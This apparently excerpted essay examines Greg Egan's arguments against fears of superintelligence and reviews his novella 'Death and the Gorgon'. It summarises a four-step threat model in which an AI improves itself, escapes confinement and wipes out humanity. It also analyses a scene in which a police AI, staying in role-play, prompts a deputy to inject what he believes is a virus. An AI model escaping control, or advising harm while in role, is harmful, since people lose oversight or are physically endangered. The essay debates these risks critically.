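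Egan didn't say which step he thought was the weakest, but whether a self-improving AI speeds up or slows down depends on how long each improvement takes. Suppose an AI takes 12 months to double its ability, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. If r is 0.5, infinitely many doublings fit into 24 months. If r is 1.1, the tenth doubling alone takes 28 months, and progress keeps slowing down. A cleverer AI works faster, which lowers r, but it also has to find improvements that its predecessors missed, which raises r. We can't tell which effect is larger just from the premise that a machine can improve itself.

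Readers of LessWrong argued about this in *What To Do* (2011), a discussion started by Alexander Kruel, who posted there as XiXiDu. One commenter pointed out that programmers already have nearly the best possible methods for many basic calculations. For example, the best known methods for finding the determinant of an n × n grid of numbers take roughly n²·⁴ steps, and no method can take fewer than about n², because it has to read every number. Most computer scientists also believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that many practical problems have no fast method that always gives an exact answer. The commenter concluded that an AI would have trouble improving itself very far through software alone and would also need better hardware, which takes factories and cooperative humans.

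Another commenter replied that the room for improvement was in the huge range of skills at which people still beat computers in 2011, not in calculating determinants. Nobody had shown, he said, that the brain's methods for those skills were close to optimal. He added that AI research was then about half a million hours old, while computer components can run a million times faster than neurons. If the speed of human thought had been the main limit on the field's progress, an AI with enough hardware might match all of that progress in a few hours or weeks.

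That is a good answer to anyone who thinks there is nothing left to improve. But it depends on thought being what limits progress, and an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person still has to wait for its experiments to finish.

The work that an AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If an AI does a tenth of a laboratory's work instantly and the other nine tenths take as long as before, the whole job goes only 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast. If the AI did nine tenths of the work instantly, the job would go ten times as fast.

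Egan was right that a machine that helps improve itself won't necessarily become all-powerful quickly. But for the same reason, slow progress while people do most of that work is weak evidence about what will happen as they do less of it.

### The Amiga and the notebook

Egan has another reason to doubt that a superintelligence would far surpass us. When Blackford asked him about the blows that science has dealt to human pride since Copernicus, Egan replied that there was a limit to them. He believes humans have already crossed a threshold that puts us on equal footing with any being that has mastered abstract reasoning. A critic on LessWrong later called this assumption "cognitive universality".

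Egan draws an analogy with computer science. A computer that can perform a certain set of basic operations is Turing complete, which means it can be programmed to carry out any calculation that any other computer can. Egan's 1988 Amiga 500 could therefore do anything his 2008 iMac could, "apart from responding to external events in real time", if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day. He suspects something similar is true of minds. Aliens with a billion-year-old culture might think faster and know more, but he believes we could understand whatever they told us, "given enough patience, and a very large notebook".

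He had already relied on this idea in *Schild's Ladder* (2002), a novel set about twenty thousand years from now. Its characters can change bodies and keep backups of their minds, but they haven't become a higher order of being. The novel isn't independent evidence for the claim, because a novelist has other reasons to write about characters readers can understand. Egan told Blackford that future minds might have experiences we would struggle to relate to, but that "there's not much point writing a novel based on that premise".

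Blackford posted the passage on his blog as *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009) and invited readers to discuss it. One reader supported Egan by citing the philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work he took to imply that we can translate the thoughts of any aliens that think. Another objected that earthworms have neurons too, so by Egan's argument they should be able to understand us. A LessWrong commenter made a similar point by imagining an ant with a lot of patience and a very large surface to mark with pheromones, and asking whether a human would bother to explain anything to it.

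The worm and the ant fail as counterexamples because Egan is talking about beings that can reason abstractly, and an ant can't read an instruction and carry it out, however much room it has to take notes. But they do raise a problem for his assumption that there is only one threshold and that we are past it, because a creature that had stopped short of a second one might have no way to tell.

Harald Striepe, another of Blackford's readers, raised a stronger objection. He argued that understanding something complicated requires holding enough of it in mind at once, which takes working memory. With a notebook and enough time, a person could carry out the steps of an alien's reasoning and write down the right answer without understanding any of it. Turing completeness guarantees only that we could do the aliens' calculations. Mathematicians often get around the limits of their memory by breaking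 a long proof into parts and learning to treat each part as a single idea. Everything an alien could know might break up this way, but Egan doesn't show that it would.

Even if Egan is right about that, humans might not have the time to keep up. The software citizens in *Diaspora* live about 800 times faster than people with bodies, so one of them could get through a 40-year career in about 18 days. At the million-fold speed that Yudkowsky thought possible, it would take 21 minutes. A human would need 800 years to think through what a mind 800 times faster thinks in one, so a human trying to keep up with it would fall another 799 years behind each year.

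A reader of Blackford's blog, signing as D, gave a more familiar example. The chess programs Rybka and Chessmaster ran on the same hardware, but Rybka was about 400 rating points stronger, enough to expect a score of about 91 per cent. Given unlimited time, either program could in principle be rewritten to calculate everything the other does, but this doesn't help Chessmaster win the game.

Universality leaves room for AIs to have advantages besides speed. A commenter in *What To Do* noted that AIs could also copy themselves, coordinate better than any group of people, and bring the average worker in every field up to the level of the best. A thousand copies of one expert, each running at 800 times human speed, would do 800,000 years of work in a year. The commenter added that the Industrial Revolution enormously changed the rate of economic growth, even though people's brains stayed the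 same. Someone else found Egan's position strange, since his own stories sometimes include civilisations that others can't reach simply because they run at such different speeds.

This reply seems logically right to me, and it does not depend on any mind having thoughts that ours could never grasp.

 Universality is about what we could understand eventually, whereas a forecast of superintelligence is about what happens in the meantime.

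According to a LessWrong reader who had gone through the 2008 thread, Egan's answer near the end relied on the idea that humans could use software with no mind of its own to keep up with any AI. The reader objected that this assumes people will always get the right tools in time and use them well. A tool that could match a superintelligence would also have to be about as capable as one, and its owners would have to be able to trust it. Building such a tool is very close to the problem that Friendly AI was supposed to solve.

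### Contrived probabilities

In 2011 Baez published his interviews with Yudkowsky on his blog, Azimuth. Baez had recently turned from pure mathematics towards environmental problems, and he asked Yudkowsky why he shouldn't work on those. In part of his answer, which appears in *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, Yudkowsky compared a future in which 95 per cent of species survive the century with one in which 80 per cent do. He said that even a large chance of getting the first instead of the second was almost impossible to trade off against "tiny probabilities" of affecting whether intelligent life has a future at all.

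In the comments on Azimuth, Egan wrote scathingly that Yudkowsky and Bostrom "contrive probabilities for immensely unlikely scenarios", then adjust the figures until their own projects rank above everything else. He thought this reasoning was irresistible partly because it appealed to people's vanity about "saving the universe", and he told Baez it was a shame he had given it so much air time.

The calculation that Egan objected to multiplies the number of lives at stake by the change in the probability of saving them. Say that 10¹⁶ future lives depend on avoiding a catastrophe, and that somebody donates $100,000 to prevent it:

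| Cut in the risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹² | 10,000 | $10 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10 | $10,000 |

A health charity that saves a life for $5,000 is a far worse choice than the first donation and a better one than the second. But nobody can distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻¹⁵, since we can't rerun history a trillion times and count the catastrophes. Baez agreed with Egan and called this "a highly unstable way to make decisions". Raising the stakes doesn't make it more stable. Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10⁵⁴ years of human life, and argued that the expected value is enormous even if this figure has only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. Dylan Matthews attacked that argument in an article, and Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) replied to him.

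The usual reply is that advocates don't think the risk is tiny. Yudkowsky told Egan on Azimuth that he put the odds of badly made AI wiping us out at easily more than 10 per cent. He said he would drop the subject and work on more realistic dangers if somebody could show by argument that the odds were below 1 per cent. *A response to Matthews on AI risk* adds that Yudkowsky himself came up with "Pascal's Mugging", a puzzle in which a stranger makes a wildly implausible promise of an astronomical reward. He presented it as an unsolved problem, not as a good reason to hand over money.

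Egan was wrong to suggest that the whole case depended on tiny probabilities, though Yudkowsky's remark to Baez had invited the criticism. The 10 per cent figure also needs support. A commenter in *What To Do* asked for calculations to support even a 1 per cent risk, and for a date. Another broke the danger into four steps: people build an AI with human-level intelligence, it improves until we can't predict what it will do, it escapes any confinement, and it is then able to wipe us out if it "wants" to. He considered every step likely and couldn't see how anyone could rationally get a total below 12 per cent. But the total varies widely between sets of guesses that are not obviously unreasonable. If each step has a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the total is 13 per cent. At 30 per cent each, it is 0.8 per cent, which is low enough that Yudkowsky would change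 jobs.

Egan wrote that Yudkowsky's arguments were all appeals to intuition, "as indeed are the counter-arguments", and that Yudkowsky was welcome to live by his own hunches. He resented the "land-grabs on terms like 'rationality' and 'altruism'", which implied that anyone with different hunches was failing at both. This complaint is reasonable, but if the evidence on both sides comes down to intuition, Egan isn't entitled to his earlier claim that the danger is immensely unlikely.

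Another commenter asked whether Egan understood how a small chance every year can add up to near certainty. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in 70 years is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰, or about 50 per cent. Someone replied, "If independent." The years may not be independent, because our estimate could be wrong for all of them for the same reason. If there is an even chance that a runaway AI is impossible, and otherwise the risk is 1 per cent a year, the risk over 70 years is about 25 per cent. This is still alarming, but the calculation will only persuade someone who already accepts an annual risk of around 1 per cent.

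A very small probability can also have an innocent explanation, which is that a donor pays for only a small share of a large project. If a billion dollars of research would reduce the risk of disaster by one percentage point, a donation of $100,000 lowers it by about one in a million, on average. But this explanation holds only if the research is effective. In *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, one person defends the Singularity Institute because its staff think the risks are quite probable, and another replies that their work would also have to be likely to avert them.

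Baez chose to keep working on the Azimuth Project, his attempt to apply mathematics to environmental problems. He said on LessWrong that he might prefer a high chance of doing a little good to a minute chance of doing a great deal, and that neither this preference nor its opposite was necessarily irrational. A critic told him that anyone who chooses consistently is maximising the expected value of something. Baez answered that the theorem behind this assumes a person can list and rank their options, which nobody can do when changing careers. He did say that his conversation with Yudkowsky had helped him decide against conventional environmentalism. Fifteen years later, in a note on Azimuth's *Interview with Micah Zarin* (2026), he regretted not having mentioned some more down-to-earth worries about AI: the energy it wastes, the companies that hope to use it to lay people off, and the oligarchs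 who are making money from it.

Kruel asked some well-known people what they would do with $100,000 that they had to give to charity. Egan said he would spend a week or two looking for a research project in tropical medicine where that amount could make a difference. If he couldn't find one, he would give the money to Médecins Sans Frontières, which he already supported. Baez and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter suggested the same charity. Egan added that he didn't believe AI posed an "existential threat" and expected $100,000 to have a negligible effect on when AI's benefits arrived or how large they were. Someone who thought the threat was real could still make the same donation if they doubted that anyone yet knew how to spend the money on reducing it.

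## "Death and the Gorgon" and the dispute over language models

Egan told Kruel that he would look for a good cause in tropical medicine. His later novella *Death and the Gorgon*, published in the January/February 2024 issue of Asimov's Science Fiction, is a murder mystery about a charity that funds cryonics. It begins after a cryonics vault collapses in an old Colorado coal mine. Falling rock kills the night guard, and 107 frozen heads thaw. Beth Andersen, the local sheriff, phones the relatives and learns that at least fifteen of the dead had won their places in a lottery. The charity, Optimized Giving (OG), holds the lottery four times a year for people with terminal illnesses and pays for the winner to be frozen, which normally costs $500,000.

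One father tells Beth that OG gave his son Aden three months to use the prize, and that Aden killed himself long before his cancer would have killed him. Beth fears that OG is putting the same pressure on Anna Grasso, a young woman with advanced bladder cancer, and follows her from Austin to Dallas, where Anna stops outside a bar and takes out a gun. Beth gets it away from her, and Anna asks, "How will I get to the future now?"

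FBI agent Linda Castillo finds that six of the winners had some connection to unsolved shootings. OG has been selling murders and recruiting dying people to commit them in exchange for a place in a vault. The recruits have no criminal record and no link to the victims. At least two of the murders targeted a crime syndicate, which apparently wrecked the mine to show that nobody who crossed it would reach paradise. The FBI eventually suspects as many as forty killings. Aden never had cancer, and faked his test results to get into the lottery.

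### What Egan took from life

OG is a parody of part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many effective altruists are longtermists, who think that affecting the far future is a key moral priority. *Comment on "Death and the Gorgon"*, a review by Zack M. Davis posted on LessWrong on New Year's Day 2025, discusses the similarities. Davis, who admits to being part of the subculture, thinks it deserves satire.

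OG spends nothing on climate change because it doesn't expect climate change to wipe out humanity, and Davis confirms that real effective altruists share this view of the danger. OG also equates any delay in settling the universe with murdering everyone who will never exist as a result. Professor Dwyer, who studies people who have left OG, puts the possible population of the future at 10⁵⁶. Losing one part in 10³³ of that population would mean 10²³ fewer lives, a trillion times the roughly 10¹¹ people who have ever lived.

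Davis calls this a somewhat uncharitable summary of Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste", which concludes that making sure we settle the universe at all matters more than doing it quickly. Suppose humanity has a billion years to use the universe and every year of delay loses an equal share of the future's value. A delay of ten million years then loses 1 per cent of that value, which is no worse than adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. OG wants to prevent extinction too, but Egan has it dwell on speed, the less important half of Bostrom's argument.

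Davis reads the invented murders as a comment on a real tendency to let the ends justify the means. Effective altruist organisations took money from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, was a huge fraud. Davis says Bankman-Fried founded it to make money for the movement. The organisations didn't know about the fraud, and most of OG's believers presumably don't know about the murders either. Still, the parallel is loose, because the real organisations received the proceeds of somebody else's crime, whereas OG arranges the killings itself.

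Egan ties the murders to the arithmetic when an OG recruiter has to justify a killing. The recruiter explains that it will make the future bigger "by a fraction", and the police arrive before he can finish. If 10⁵⁶ lives are at stake, one death is a negligible loss. A longtermist can answer that murder is wrong whatever the total, but must then accept that the total doesn't decide every moral question.

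Beth solves the case partly by asking why OG, whose members want every dollar to have the greatest possible impact, would hold a lottery to freeze a few random strangers. So Egan knows the group's doctrine well enough to use a departure from it as a clue.

### A million miles of rope

When Beth was six or seven, she thought she could beat the speed of light by swinging a very long rope around her head. At high school she learned that no part of the rope could go that fast, however much energy she put in. But within weeks of having the idea, she had realised that nobody could control a rope a million miles long. She compares OG to a child who hasn't noticed this yet and will either trip over the rope or end up with it around their throat.

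Davis considers this a substantive argument. Even if the future is enormous, it would be surprising if a nonprofit today could steer it, and nobody should believe it can just because the stakes make a good story. The argument also goes further than Egan's complaint about contrived probabilities, because an attempt to help could do harm. If a project has a probability *a* of saving N future people and a probability *b* of preventing their existence, its expected effect is N × (*a* − *b*) lives. A larger N raises the stakes but doesn't help anyone find out whether *a* is bigger than *b*.

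The rope argument is strongest against plans to shape the next trillion years and weaker against efforts to stop an imminent disaster. Beth herself thinks we should nudge a dangerous meteor off course, which would help everyone who came afterwards, even if no one could foresee their lives. One LessWrong commenter took her to mean that powerful AI is so far away that we can't influence it yet. On that reading, the argument depends on a forecast and gets weaker as AI improves.

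### Ideas that Egan mocks without answering

Anna started out as a healthy sceptic. At fifteen she was posting happily about astronomy, books and playing the cello. At some point she found forums that promised to teach rational thinking, where peer pressure and talk of trillions of future deaths slowly wore down her scepticism. The narrator says she came to believe that AIs might conquer the world, that the universe might be a simulation, and that aliens might destroy us because we settled the galaxy too late. These are "stale clichés from fifty-year-old science fiction", and a bright teenager could have had fun taking them apart.

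Davis objects that Egan doesn't argue against them either, and calls this "mere dismissal". Bostrom's simulation argument is that, given some assumptions about minds, if future civilisations could simulate their ancestors, either they won't want to or we are probably in a simulation, because simulated histories would outnumber the real one. The line about aliens probably refers to work by Hanson and colleagues on why we see none. If a civilisation spreads fast enough, its neighbours can see it coming only for a short period before it reaches them. Either argument may be wrong, but an idea isn't false because a novelist used it first. Egan was one of the novelists who wrote about simulation before Bostrom did, publishing *Permutation City* years before Bostrom's paper.

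Davis also defends Egan, suggesting that satire may be the wrong place for counterarguments because they are long and don't advance the plot, so a story can mock a group's grandiosity and leave the ideas to other writers. This defends the portrait of Anna well, since a cult can prey on people whether or not its doctrine is true. But it doesn't justify the narrator's verdict on the ideas themselves, a verdict Egan plainly wants readers to share.

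Egan does argue in places, though. The narrator complains that people on the forums treat calculations based on numbers "plucked out of the air" as a sound basis for action, a complaint Egan had made to Baez's readers in 2011. He also gives Beth's husband, Gary, a solid case against cryonics. Gary would be happy to wake up in a robot body with his memories and personality intact, but he argues that freezing damages the brain and that no future software can recover the lost information. It could only take "a template for a generic person with my background" and adjust it with whatever hints were left. This is close to side-loading in *Zendegi*, and Beth rejects it for much the same reason as Nasim. Gary simply assumes that very little information survives freezing, which is still an open question.

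### "Steve Fever" and the charge of inconsistency

In the last line of the novella, Beth jokes about how hard it is to get software good enough to catch "the fools who believe that they're going to be omnipotent". Davis takes "they" to mean the computers, though it could mean the fools, some of whom expect to own dozens of planets. Davis finds it odd that Egan singles out this belief, given his own fiction. In "Steve Fever" (2007), tiny machines keep taking over people's bodies to try to bring their dead inventor back to life. The Phites in "Crystal Nights" don't want what their maker wants. The citizens of *Diaspora* are peaceful, but at 800 times human speed they could have destroyed the fleshers in a war. Davis argues that someone who can imagine software with the wrong goals and software with a huge advantage should find it plausible that one program might have both.

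Egan could reply that these are only SF-grade ideas. His stories show what he considers conceivable, which he can consistently think very unlikely. But the stories make it hard for him to treat the idea as silly. Davis also points out that Russell, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the philosophers David Chalmers and Daniel Dennett all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Davis concedes in a footnote that the statement's organiser came to the subject partly through effective altruism, but it would be hard to call all the signatories dupes.

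Davis is puzzled that Egan dislikes people who share so many of his interests. Egan once joked on Twitter that some of them still liked his "early, funny ones", written before there was a cult to mock. Commenters on LessWrong have guessed at his reasons. One suggested the narcissism of small differences. Another suggested that he dislikes the billionaires who support AI and so needs AI to be worthless, and a third that he feels guilty about readers who took his fiction literally. None of these guesses, even if correct, would affect whether his arguments are sound.

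### The deputy and the syringe

The novella also satirizes the use of AI in policing. Bogi Takács, an editor who recommended it in the newsletter *AI tomorrow, or today?* (2024), listed that subject before "strange yet eerily familiar tech cults". Beth's department is trying out Sherlock, an assistant built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Her deputy, Ken Osgood, calls it "he", trades puns with it and is delighted when it writes a rap about how the two of them would take a bullet for each other.

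Sherlock is often useful. It finds Professor Dwyer and spots that Anna's posts resemble Aden's. It also works out Anna's real name without a warrant, which puts Beth at risk of a month in prison. Beth points out that a program may have read every statute without knowing the legal status of its own actions.

For the sting, Beth borrows three old forum accounts from people who have left OG, and Sherlock writes new posts in their style. Ken plays one of these people, DarkCardinal, who has liver cancer. An OG recruiter called Hermes takes him for a walk in Boston and hands him a syringe that supposedly contains drug-resistant hepatitis. Sherlock, which has been feeding Ken his lines through an implant beside his eardrum, predicts that DarkCardinal would think for a while and then "he'd go ahead and take the injection", and Ken does. The syringe turns out to contain only saline. Ken claims he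 knew it was a bluff, since some winners had lived for years. Beth doubts it, because she knew of only one winner who had lasted nearly two years, and nothing linked that one to a shooting.

Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how realistic this is. One thought it a likely failure for a model of about GPT-4's ability, since a human partner would have realised what was about to happen to Ken, but a model writing dialogue for DarkCardinal might not. Another expected Anthropic's Claude to get it right, in which case the lesson would be not to make friends with Sherlock in particular. A third blamed the instructions, saying that if you tell a model you are undercover and a cult wants you to inject a virus, it will advise against it, but if you ask what a cultist would do, it will correctly answer that a cultist would inject it. Someone else added that a good friend could also predict that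 a member of the Peoples Temple would drink the poison at Jonestown.

The third commenter is right about the mechanism. A language model can accurately answer the question "What would this character do?" and still give terrible advice to the person playing the character, so Egan describes a real way role-play can go wrong. But Beth's explanation, that Sherlock had "no real conception of what might happen if its words were acted on", doesn't follow from the scene. A system that understood the danger perfectly might have given the same answer if its makers had told it only to supply lines. The Jonestown comparison also overlooks that Sherlock is prompting a man who has the needle in his hand, not explaining the past to a historian. Anyone designing such a product ought to make it break character at that point.

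Egan blames Castillo as well as the software. She is listening live and understands what a syringe full of virus means. When Beth begs her to send someone in, Castillo says that Ken knows how to signal for help and should handle it himself. Afterwards Beth wants to keep Sherlock's tools, add safeguards and stop pretending that it is a colleague. This modest proposal would be sensible even if the software were much cleverer.

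### "Didicosm"

A year earlier Egan had written "Didicosm" (2023), a sadder story about a person who dies for an idea. Charlotte's father reads a popular science book which claims that everything possible happens somewhere in an infinite universe. He kills himself, expecting to live on in a better part of it. His reasoning resembles the dust theory of *Permutation City*, with infinite space in place of the dust. Charlotte becomes a cosmologist and helps show that space is finite but has no edge. It joins up with itself, so someone who travelled far enough in a straight line could end up back where they started. The book's author then claims that there are many finite universes instead.

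An angry reviewer on LessWrong accused Egan of turning the physicist Max Tegmark into a straw man and unfairly mocking people who worry about AI. In one line, a character looks back on a time when powerful people believed AI was "on the verge of bootstrapping itself to superintelligence". The reviewer complained that Charlotte demands humility from cosmologists but shows none about AI. A commenter fairly objected that Egan had simply set the story in a future where the feared superintelligence never arrived, which proves nothing about the real future. Another reader thought the review missed the point, because Charlotte's real quarrel is with her father, who left her to cope with his death.

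### Google's photograph and AI mathematics

Egan's scepticism about AI products goes back at least to August 2012, when Google started showing a photograph of another Gregory Egan, a professor at Monash University, beside the writer's biography. The science fiction editor Patrick Nielsen Hayden publicised the mistake in *Google, the stupidity amplifier* (2012). Egan explained in the comments that he had persuaded a Spanish blogger to delete the picture that misled Google, but Google then took another picture of the same man from the university's site. "I guess that's what they call 'machine learning'," he wrote. A former Google employee replied that dozens of separate systems built the index, so an error fixed in one could come back through another.

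Egan kept a page about the affair on his site. By 2016 he was calling it "laughable" to think that Google would ever use its "AI" to make sense of information on the web. One LessWrong commenter described this as a crank's attempt to disprove AI. Another answered that Egan was attacking one company's methods and had never denied that a machine could think. The second reading fits his forecasts of the 1990s, but the word "ever" made this remark a forecast too, and it was wrong. Google's Gemini models now routinely read web pages, compare them and answer questions about them, though they make mistakes.

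He also seems to have expected slow progress when he wrote "Death and the Gorgon". Beth was a teenager when NASA first changed an asteroid's orbit, in a 2022 test, and she has a ten-year-old daughter, so the story takes place in the 2030s at the earliest. Yet Sherlock is barely more capable than the chatbots of 2023. Egan may have moved current technology into the future only to make fun of it, but he also has Beth think of Sherlock's "statistical tables", which describes a neural network poorly. A neural network stores what it has learned in billions of numbers that training adjusts together, and nobody can look up an answer in them as in a table.

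In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for gifted school students, by solving five of the six problems. The problems were new, so the models can't have been repeating what Beth calls "random internet chatter". By late 2026, AI had also solved some famous open problems.

The proofs count heavily against Egan's picture of what language models can do, but much less against his warning about Sherlock. A deputy can't check Sherlock's advice line by line, as mathematicians can check a proof. The proofs also don't show whether any of these systems is conscious.

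Egan asks visitors to *Greg Egan's Home Page*, which he revised on 11 April 2026, not to send him "slabs of text disgorged by chatbots" for comment. He also warns that photographs online that are said to be of him still show half a dozen other men.
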